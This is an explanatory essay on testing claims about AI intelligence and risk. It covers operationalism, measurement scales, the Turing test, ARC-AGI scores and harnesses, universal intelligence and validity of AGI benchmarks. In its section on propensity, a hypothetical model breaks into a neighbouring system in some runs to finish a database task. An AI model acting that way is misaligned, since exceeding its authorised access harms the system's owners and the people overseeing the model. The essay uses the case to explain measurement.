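# Testing claims about machine intelligence and claims about machine risk

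## What makes a claim testable

People claim that artificial intelligence (AI) systems are intelligent, that they can do particular jobs, or that they are dangerous. Such a claim is testable if people who disagree about it could agree in advance on a procedure, and on which results would support the claim and which would count against it. Physicists, psychologists and programmers developed most of the ideas needed to do this during the twentieth century, usually in debates about subjects other than AI.

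Suppose a company releases a new language model, an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and can also write and run computer code. Two claims follow:

- "This model can find serious flaws in widely used software."
- "This model will contribute to more than $1 billion of damage within a year."

A tester could start checking the software claim, that the model can find flaws in software, right away by giving it some software. The damage claim, that attackers will use the model to do damage within twelve months, is related because attackers use software flaws to do damage. But whether it is true depends on what attackers, defenders and victims do over those twelve months.

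### Defining a concept by a procedure

Neither claim can be tested yet, because people can disagree about what "serious" or "contribute" means. The usual remedy is an operational definition, which specifies a procedure and the result that would show that a concept applies. To define "serious flaw," for example, testers might give the model the source code of fifty popular programs and a week of computing time, then count a flaw as serious if the program's maintainers can reproduce it and it lets an outsider run commands on the machine. Critics may still disagree with the definition, but they have specific details to dispute.

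The idea comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won a Nobel Prize in 1946 for his work on high pressures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his laboratory reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every known gauge broke down at those pressures. He had to devise one new measure after another, and he began to wonder what a concept means when nobody can measure it.

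Bridgman's main example in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) was length. A surveyor measures a house lot by laying a rod along it repeatedly and counting. Even that takes care, because a warm rod is longer than a cold one. A rod can't be used for a fast-moving particle or a distant star, so physicists use other procedures, many of them involving light. Bridgman concluded that two procedures give two concepts, which strictly ought to have two names, but he allowed a shared name if the procedures agreed wherever both were possible. He held that the concept had no meaning beyond the range that anyone had measured.

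The same caution applies to tests of how well models find and exploit software flaws. One tester might count the crashes a model triggers while another counts the break-ins it completes, and the two counts could rank two models in opposite orders. A good score on toy programs of a few hundred lines also may not carry over to a web browser with millions of lines.

Bridgman went further and wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". This became the doctrine of operationalism, which most philosophers came to reject. The classic objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits in this form to the philosopher Donald Gillies, is that the doctrine makes every measurement correct by definition. If "intelligence" just means the score on a certain test, nobody can ask whether the test measures intelligence. Yet people do ask this, and sometimes they find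 that a test is bad, so the concept must be more than the procedure.

Another philosopher, Carl Hempel, objected that having a separate concept for every way of measuring length or temperature would leave science with an endless number of concepts. Much of science's success, he argued, comes from treating many measurements as measurements of one thing and revising the procedures as the theory improves. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his formula, taken out of context, was "going too far". The behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who supported the general approach, also wrote in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28* that the formula "cannot be taken literally".

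A more modest and more useful version of the idea survived. The psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, measured hunger as the time since a rat's last feeding. He needed to hold hunger constant while he studied something else, and he did not think that hunger was a number of hours. The definition of "serious flaw" above is likewise good enough to run a test with, and testers should change it if it turns out to miss flaws that attackers would value.

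### What a thermometer measures

A construct is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from several measurements. Hunger, reasoning ability and general skill at breaking into computers are all constructs. Measuring a construct can go wrong in two ways. The measurements may be unreliable, so that repeating them under the same conditions gives different answers. Or they may be consistent but lack construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high, for example, is reliable but inaccurate. Reliability is much easier to check than validity because it only takes repetition, so a test can become known for its precision before anyone has worked out what it measures.

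Temperature was once a vague idea too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, people first ordered things from hot to cold by crude methods, then built thermoscopes, which show a change in warmth but have no numbered scale. Thermometers added the numbers, but different fluids expand unevenly relative to one another, so thermometers filled with different fluids can agree at two fixed points and disagree in between. Finding out which fluid expands evenly would require a thermometer already known to be right. The physicist Ernst Mach thought the question had no answer until scientists chose a standard fluid by convention. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes a less arbitrary process, in which rough instruments supported a better theory, the theory supported better instruments, and each round corrected the last.

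A concept that starts out vague can therefore still become measurable. Temperature did because theory and many different instruments converged, but tests of machine intelligence may not converge in the same way.

Measurement scales also differ in how much information they give. A thermoscope has an ordinal scale, so it shows which of two objects is hotter, but not by how much. Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal changes, so a rise from 20 to 30 degrees is the same as a rise from 30 to 40. Ratios of Celsius temperatures are meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. For two ovens at 60°C and 30°C, the ratio is 2 in Celsius but about 1.6 in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 140 and 86 degrees. Ratios are meaningful only on a ratio scale such as kelvin, which starts from absolute zero and on which the warmer oven is about 10% hotter.

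Stevens (1946), the psychologist who named these types, classed intelligence scales as ordinal in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, though he thought they were meant to approximate interval scales. A later version of his table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw test scores as ordinal too. If that is right, a model whose score rises from 80% to 90% has not necessarily improved as much as one whose score rises from 40% to 50%.

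Comparing averages can mislead when grades show only the order of severity. For example, testers might grade software flaws from 1 (minor) to 4 (critical). If model A finds one flaw of grade 1 and one of grade 4, its average is 2.5. If model B finds two of grade 3, its average is higher, at 3. But if the testers relabel the top grade as 10 because critical flaws are far worse than the rest, model A's average rises to 5.5 while model B's stays at 3. The ranking of the models reverses even though the order of the grades has not changed.

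Stevens did not want to ban such averages, and he admitted that they often lead to fruitful results. Some statisticians think the classification does more harm than good. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use it to design statistical software overlook old criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Whoever is right, it takes little work to relabel the grades and check whether the ranking changes.

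Wang (2022) points out in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* that a property may not be measurable even if some systems can be compared on it, because it may have no natural unit and some pairs of systems may have no order. For example, if one model is better at finding flaws in browsers and another is better at finding them in operating systems, we can't say which is better at finding flaws overall without deciding how much each kind of program matters.

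### One success and any number of failures

The software claim escapes most of these difficulties because it needs no scale. It needs a flaw.

Logicians would call "the model can do X" an existence claim, and one success proves it. "The model can never do X" is a universal claim, which one success refutes but no number of failures can prove, because the next attempt might succeed. The success has to be the model's own. If a model is asked to find a flaw and its training text described that flaw, it may only have repeated the description. If a person picked the one correct report out of ten thousand wrong ones, that person did a good part of the work.

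In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1969) concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. He gave the example of a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Checking the circuit on all 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years.

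As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes, a tester can rule out bugs by trying every possible input when there are few enough of them. Language models have far too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10<sup>500</sup> possible prompts just 100 pieces long. Dijkstra's alternative was to prove from a program's structure that it must be correct, which works best for programs written with a proof in mind. But the billions of numbers inside a language model come from training, and nobody designs them one by one. So tests of AI tend to give stronger evidence when a model succeeds than when it fails.

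The claim that a model will cause a billion dollars of damage within a year is more testable than the claim that it can never do X, because it has a deadline. Damage on that scale traced to the model would prove the claim, and a year without such damage would refute it. But the result is known only after the year is over, when it is too late to prevent any damage.

### Capability, propensity, hazard, harm and risk

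A good deal of confusion comes from sliding between the two claims as if one contained the other. Several steps lie between them.

A capability is something a system would reliably succeed at if people directed it at the task with suitable prompting and tools. A system can have a capability that has never been tested, just as sugar is soluble even if it never touches water. Hempel criticized the operationalists partly for failing to define properties of this kind. For example, a model may be capable of finding flaws that nobody has asked it to look for. One success shows that a task is possible for the system, but it takes repeated trials to show how often the system succeeds.

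Propensity is how often a system behaves in a given way under given conditions. Suppose testers ask a model to speed up a slow database, and in 3 runs out of 1,000 it breaks into a neighbouring system to get the job done. Its propensity to do so is 0.3% in that setting, but could be different in another. Propensity differs from capability, since a model can be very capable of break-ins and almost never attempt one unasked, while a less skilled model might attempt them often and fail.

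A hazard is a source of possible harm. The ability to find software flaws is a hazard if criminals can use it, but maintainers can use the same ability to repair the software. Harm is what actually happens to somebody, such as a hospital losing its patient records. Risk combines the possible harms from a hazard with their probability and severity over a stated period. Both probability and severity are needed because a 1% chance of losing $10 billion and a certain loss of $100 million have the same expected cost, $100 million, but only the first could result in a $10 billion loss.

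A high score on a capability test does not settle how large the risk is. The International AI Safety Report 2026, backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, discusses this gap for weapons. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it finds substantial uncertainty about how far AI's weapons-related capabilities raise real-world risk, because building a weapon involves practical barriers that a model does not remove. The report also distinguishes current harm from possible future risks. In a passage quoted in ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, it states that general-purpose AI is "already causing real-world harm", and that further advances may bring risks "that have not yet materialized".

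### Four questions to ask of any claim

*Is the outcome defined?* Defining the outcome for the software claim takes a list of programs and a rule for confirming flaws. The damage claim is less exact than its dollar figure suggests. Its definition must settle whether the total includes the wages of staff who spend a month installing repairs, and whether a model contributed to an attack if a gang planned it alone and used the model only to translate the ransom note. Legislators face the same problem when they write catastrophic harm into law. The damage claim is harder to define than the software claim, but careful, tedious drafting can solve much of the problem.

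A claim is easier to test when testers can produce the outcome on demand. To test a claim about a model's intelligence, they can set the model to work on a private copy of a program, watch what it does and try again the next day with better tools. They cannot responsibly cause $1 billion of damage to test a claim about risk. They can only stage parts of the scenario, such as a break-in on a replica of a company's network, and infer from those parts whether the whole could happen.

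Claims differ in how many observations they need. One confirmed flaw is enough to establish the software claim, if the claim is only that the task can be done. A failure is much weaker evidence. If 300 independent attempts all fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1% per attempt, and this applies only to attempts made in the same way. The damage claim covers one model in one year, so it yields one observation. If a forecaster had put the chance of such damage at 10% every year, rejecting that figure by the same 95% standard would take 29 consecutive years without such damage, and the model would be out of use long before then.

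*What result would count against the claim?* Strictly, no result could refute the software claim as worded, because after any failure its defenders can ask for a better prompt or another week. Testers make failure possible by adding limits, such as requiring the model to find at least one serious flaw in a specified set of fifty programs within a week for under $10,000. The damage claim can be refuted as long as it is worded with "will" and someone is adding up the losses. If it gives a probability instead, a year without damage is much weaker evidence against it. Someone who began the year evenly divided between a 10% chance of damage and a 1% chance would end it still giving the higher figure a 48% chance of being right. If "will" becomes "could", a year without damage does not contradict the claim at all.

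## Definitions of machine intelligence written as measurements

To test the claim that a model is intelligent, someone must first choose a procedure, because intelligence has no obvious sign to look for, unlike the ability to find software flaws. Since 1950, researchers have proposed measures based on typed conversations, household chores, jobs, a mathematical formula and puzzle games. These measure different things and can rank the same machines differently.

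### The imitation game

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought was too vague to discuss, with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place against a human opponent. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before.

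Turing argued that if people could not tell the machine from the human in conversation, they would have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. The conversation could cover almost any subject, so the machine would need broad abilities. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle later objected that a machine might produce the right behaviour without intelligence or understanding.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. This prediction was separate from the test, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, but many people have taken it for the pass mark. In 2014 the organisers of a Turing test event used the 70% figure to announce that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed.

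Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the best-known modern test, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human. A machine as convincing as a person would be chosen half the time.

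In a test of 1,023 games, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Both models had instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and doesn't know much about the world. When the models played without that persona, interrogators picked them only 36% and 38% of the time, respectively. The researchers also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were not guessing. It was picked in 23% of its games, about the same as the 21% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that played without a persona.

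The median five-minute game had only eight messages. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) removed the time limit. They also ran Turing's original game between a man and a woman, because they took his pass mark to be the interrogators' success rate in that game. Only one interrogator chose wrongly in 37 games against GPT-4-Turbo. But that model is older than GPT-4.5, so the result doesn't show that the time limit explains the earlier passes. A 15-minute version of Jones and Bergen's experiment, which Temtsin and colleagues describe, is better evidence. LLaMa won 56% of those games against Prolific participants, down from 65% in the five-minute version, and GPT-5 won 59%. The extra time may have helped the interrogators, but they still chose the machine as the human more often than they chose the person.

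Whether a system passes also depends on the pass mark. *Who are you?* reports an earlier version of the test, in which the interrogator talked to only one partner. Interrogators judged the best GPT-4 setup to be human in 49.7% of games, and real humans to be human in 66%. Some would count GPT-4's result as a pass because it is close to 50%, but it is below the rate for real humans.

The game has also drifted from what Turing meant it to measure. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a human. A machine can therefore fail by showing too much knowledge, and GPT-4.5 did better when it was instructed to seem less knowledgeable. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness, and that intelligence alone is no longer enough to pass it.

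### Chores, degrees and jobs

Another approach is to drop the imitation and list things an intelligent machine should be able to do. Most such lists are meant to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI differ, but it broadly means a system that matches human cognitive ability across most domains.

The coffee test, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. It has to find the coffee maker, coffee, water and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a robot college student test, in which a machine would enrol at a university, take the same classes as human students and earn a degree.

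These tests have clear outcomes, and a bystander could judge the coffee test. But they cover very few abilities. A company could spend years building a robot that makes coffee in any kitchen and can't do anything else. A degree requires a wider range of abilities, but it rewards the kind of knowledge that language models absorb from text, and a model could do well in most written exams without being able to navigate a campus.

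Nils Nilsson, a founder of robotics research, proposed an employment test in 2005. To pass, AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress. OpenAI's charter similarly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The fraction of jobs that machines can do depends on whether we count occupations or workers. Suppose machines can do 40 of 100 occupations, and those 40 employ 10% of workers. The fraction is 40% if we count occupations and 10% if we count workers. Jobs also change as machines take over parts of them, so scores from 2005 and 2026 would refer to different lists of jobs.

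Nilsson also saw that engineers could write a separate program for every job, in which case a high score would reflect the engineers' work more than any machine's intelligence. He wanted general systems that could be taught a job much as people are.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that did not depend on human jobs or human conversation. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

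Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze with a prize at the exit. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

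K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 20-bit shortest program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit shortest program. We multiply the agent's reward in each environment by that environment's weight, then add up the results, as the sign Σ indicates. The total, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the agent's intelligence.

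Equal weights would not work because there are infinitely many environments and the total could be infinite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper about making decisions when data are missing, welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. One reason to doubt it is that the environments people care about, such as hospitals or courtrooms, may not have short programs.

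There is a more technical problem with K. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which theorists call the reference machine. Suppose only three environments exist. Agent A is good at continuing patterns and agent B is good at mazes. Language 1 has a built-in command for patterns, so its programs for the pattern, the card game and the maze are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Language 2 has a built-in command for mazes, and its lengths are 3, 2 and 1. (Real programs would be far longer.)

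| Environment | Reward for A | Reward for B | Weight in language 1 | Weight in language 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Playing a card game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Crossing a maze | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

In language 1, agent A scores 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.60 and agent B scores 0.15 + 0.125 + 0.10 = 0.375. In language 2, A scores about 0.34 and B about 0.56, so B now counts as more intelligent even though neither agent has changed.

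The standard reply to this comes from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity. A program in one language can run in another if we add a translator, so the shortest programs for the same task in the two languages differ in length by at most the length of a translator. That limit is useful for very long programs but helps little here, because the shortest programs get most of the weight and a translator of only 10 bits could change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

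Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any agent a computer could run, however foolish, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as you like to the maximum. That machine uses a language whose shortest programs describe worlds that punish any departure from the agent's behaviour. If the agent always presses the left button, for example, these worlds permanently stop rewarding anyone who presses the right one, so always pressing left is close to the best thing to do. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, by construction gets the top score on its own reference machine, but the same method can produce another machine on which it scores close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter concluded that intelligence defined this way is entirely subjective.

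Even with a fixed language, nobody can calculate the score exactly. To show that a program is the shortest for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those never finish running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will finish. We can keep finding shorter programs, but we can't in general confirm that we have found the shortest.

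Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a practical version of the measure. They chose a very small programming language as the reference machine, generated random programs in it to serve as environments, and averaged the rewards that several learning algorithms earned. This gives a usable test, but choosing a language by convention is harder to justify than choosing a standard fluid for thermometers. Changing the fluid rarely changes which of two objects measures as hotter, while Leike and Hutter's result means that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores as more intelligent.

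The formula also leaves out the resources an agent uses. An agent that takes a thousand years to choose each move gets the same score as one that chooses the same moves in a second each. The formula doesn't reward learning itself, so an agent that starts with the right answers scores at least as well as one that has to work them out.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a different definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a high level of skill at a task is little evidence of intelligence, because developers can program the solution in or train the system on so many examples that it has little left to work out. A chess program that beats every human may be unable to learn draughts.

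Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Three quantities matter besides the skill itself:

- **Priors** are what the system already has that helps with the task before it starts learning, whether from its designers or, in the case of animals, from evolution.
- **Experience** is the relevant information the system receives while it learns.
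- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the final test goes beyond what the training covered. It is zero if the best solution to the training examples also solves the test.

For a single task, leaving out several weights, the score is roughly skill times generalisation difficulty, divided by the sum of priors and experience. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new card game, and both start with 2 units of useful priors. If the first needs 2 units of experience and the second needs 18, the divisors are 4 and 20, so the first scores five times as high.

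Chollet's full formula, like Legg and Hutter's, can't be calculated exactly because it relies on the lengths of shortest programs, which it uses to measure priors, experience and difficulty. To apply it to a language model, we would also need to know how much of the model's training text was relevant to the card game. In practice, Chollet designed a test intended to hold these quantities steady.

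### The ARC-AGI tests

That test is now called ARC-AGI-1, where ARC stands for "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles limit the role of priors by assuming only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry. They also limit experience, because each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples. Official scoring uses puzzles that developers have not seen.

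The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, followed the original ARC benchmark with ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format is the same, but the puzzles take people around 300 seconds instead of 30. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. There are no instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

| Version | Early scores | Best scores in late 2026 |
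|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 20% for the winner of the first contest, in 2020 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | single digits at launch; 24% for the winner of the 2025 contest | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% | 100%, or 81.2% under stricter conditions |

The figures for late 2026, except the 81.2%, come from ARC Prize's leaderboard. They are not perfectly comparable with the contest results, because contest entries run offline and face a different hidden set of puzzles. But contest scores have also risen. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that this year's ARC-AGI-2 winner scored 91.25%.

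The percentages for ARC-AGI-3 need some explanation. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, sets out a score based on how many moves a system makes, compared with people who are also playing for the first time. For each level:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)<sup>2</sup>

where h is the number of moves in the human baseline and a is the number the AI makes. If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 scores 25% for the level and one that takes 100 scores 1%. (In practice the foundation stops a run at five times the human median.) Later levels count for more. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a system solved almost nothing: one that finished every level with four times as many moves as the baseline would score only about 6%.

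Squaring the ratio of human moves to system moves can change which system scores higher. Suppose one system finishes half the games at human efficiency and fails the rest, while another finishes all of them but takes 1.5 times as many moves as a human. They score 50% and 67% without squaring, and 50% and 44% with it. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise inefficient play heavily, which fits Chollet's definition, but someone who cared more about finishing games would prefer the unsquared ranking.

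Humans can solve 100% of the games in the sense that some untrained people can solve each one. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the test only if at least two finished it. The average person would not necessarily finish them all.

#### What the score gains did to the claims

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from before the launch, presented ARC-AGI-3 as a benchmark that would identify what was still missing for AGI. At first it seemed to do so. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on those in ARC-AGI-2, but only 7.8% on the games in ARC-AGI-3.

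One explanation is that the models had partly learned the puzzle format. The foundation's paper describes how developers could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC, perhaps unintentionally. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning used the right colours for ARC's number codes, such as green for 3, even though the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colours. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but we can't tell from it how much they raised the score.

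OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives another explanation for the low scores on the games. OpenAI says the official harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use, lowered GPT-5.6's score. Letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condensing long histories to fit its memory roughly tripled the score.

The same issue came up on a larger scale in September with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% under the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves, the model scored 99.9% and cost less to run. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on the higher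 score. Many people also compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

ARC Prize now reports both scores. At launch it had said that official scores would use no harness, because people could build their own knowledge of the games into one. That objection doesn't apply to the adapter, which contains no hints about the games. People also remember what they were thinking a move ago, so it seems reasonable to let a model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The advantage of the standard harness is that it is the same for every company's model.

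The choice affects which model comes first. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.7%. Faisal reports that under the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 81.2% to 70.3%. This resembles the example of the two agents and the two programming languages, but with real models.

The gains refuted at least one prediction. Before the launch, the foundation had expected that AI systems would still need more moves than people even when they finished a game. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize acknowledged this and called the result a major milestone, but added that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

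The foundation had said in advance that a top score would not prove AGI, which counts against the objection that it is moving the goalposts. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and success on coloured grids can't prove a claim about every skill. A low ARC score was evidence against AGI in this sense, provided the harness was fair, while a high score mainly removes that evidence. The games are also simpler than most of life, with fixed rules and a definite way to win. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, about inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

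ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are now close to saturation, the point at which models score too high for a test to distinguish between them. ARC-AGI-3 is also close to saturation if models use the adapter, and it took about six months to get there.

### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind classified systems by performance and generality. They thought it was a mistake to look for a single threshold for AGI.

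Performance has five levels above "no AI". An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, and a Virtuoso system reaches the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The percentiles cover only people who have the skill, so a translation system is compared with people who speak both languages.

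Generality has only two categories. A narrow system handles a specific task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023, "Levels of AGI" rated AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as Emerging AGI. No system had yet reached Competent AGI, which requires performing at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

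This makes some disagreements easier to sort out, since one person may be talking about performance and another about generality. But the paper provides a scheme for classifying results and doesn't include a test. It also doesn't specify which tasks should be on the list, and that choice matters a lot. If "most" means more than half, a system at the 51st percentile on 60 of 100 tasks and hopeless at the others would count as Competent. A system at the 99th percentile on 45 tasks and the 49th on the other 55 would not, although most employers would rather have it. A later proposal, the AGI score, takes its list of abilities from research on human intelligence tests.

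### Ranking a language model and a robot

Two imaginary systems illustrate how much the choice of definition matters. The first is a language model trained on most of the internet that can write, program and answer questions, but has no body. The second is a household robot that can't use language but can learn almost any chore after watching someone do it twice, even in a house it has never seen.

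The language model easily wins the imitation game because the robot can't type a reply, but the robot wins the coffee test. The language model would get further towards a degree, at least in subjects without laboratory work. Under the employment test, the language model can probably do more kinds of job, but the robot might score higher if we count workers instead of kinds of job, because so many people clean, cook and carry things.

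Universal intelligence cannot rank agents until somebody picks a reference machine, which is in effect a programming language. A language with built-in commands for text would tend to favour a language model, and one with built-in commands for moving objects around a room would tend to favour a robot.

A system's score under Chollet's definition depends on the range of tasks tested. The robot scores very well on chores because it needs only two demonstrations. The language model may also learn new word games from two examples, but it has already trained on trillions of words of text, and its score depends on how many of those words we count as relevant experience.

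On DeepMind's scale, generality means being able to do a wide range of non-physical tasks. The language model could therefore be rated as general, but the robot would be narrow even if it did housework better than any person.

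## Human ability tests and whether AI scores are valid

Psychologists have tested people's mental abilities for more than a century, so their tests can serve as a list of abilities a generally intelligent machine should have. In 2025 a group of AI researchers used that list to define AGI and to score two OpenAI models against it. But a test that measures reasoning or memory in people may measure something else in a machine.

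### Four kinds of validity

Nobody can see from a score whether a test has construct validity. Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence instead.

A test has content validity if its questions cover all the important parts of the construct. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark made only of AIME questions leaves out arithmetic with large, awkward numbers, which language models have been worse at.

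A test has predictive validity if its scores predict performance elsewhere. For example, a medical licensing exam would have predictive validity for AI models if those with higher scores gave patients better advice. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites research which found that models' clinical knowledge did not carry over to their conversations with people. One possible reason is that patients may forget to mention symptoms that an exam question would list.

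Two tests of the same construct should also rank models in broadly the same order, a property called convergent validity. Kearns's example is a pair of mathematics benchmarks, MATH and the much harder FrontierMath. If models that do well on one are no better than average on the other, at least one benchmark is measuring something besides mathematical skill.

Tests also need discriminant validity. Scores on MATH, for example, should predict scores on FrontierMath better than they predict scores on a geography quiz. If they don't, we have no evidence that MATH measures mathematics in particular. Discriminant validity can also fail when a test depends on an ability that its designers did not mean to measure. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test, uses visual patterns. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on these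 puzzles when they received written descriptions instead of pictures, so for those models the picture version was partly a test of vision.

One kind of evidence for validity does not guarantee the others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) compared structural tests of validity, which look at how scores relate to one another, with predictive tests, and the two kinds of test gave conflicting results for economic benchmarks.

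### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its proficiency at them. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in three layers. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory are below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as repeating a list of digits, are at the bottom. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and seeing which scores tended to rise and fall together. Almost all major intelligence tests given one-on-one now follow it to some degree.

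Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains worth 10 points each, so a perfect score is 100%.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
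| Working memory | Put a short list of made-up words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to a rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
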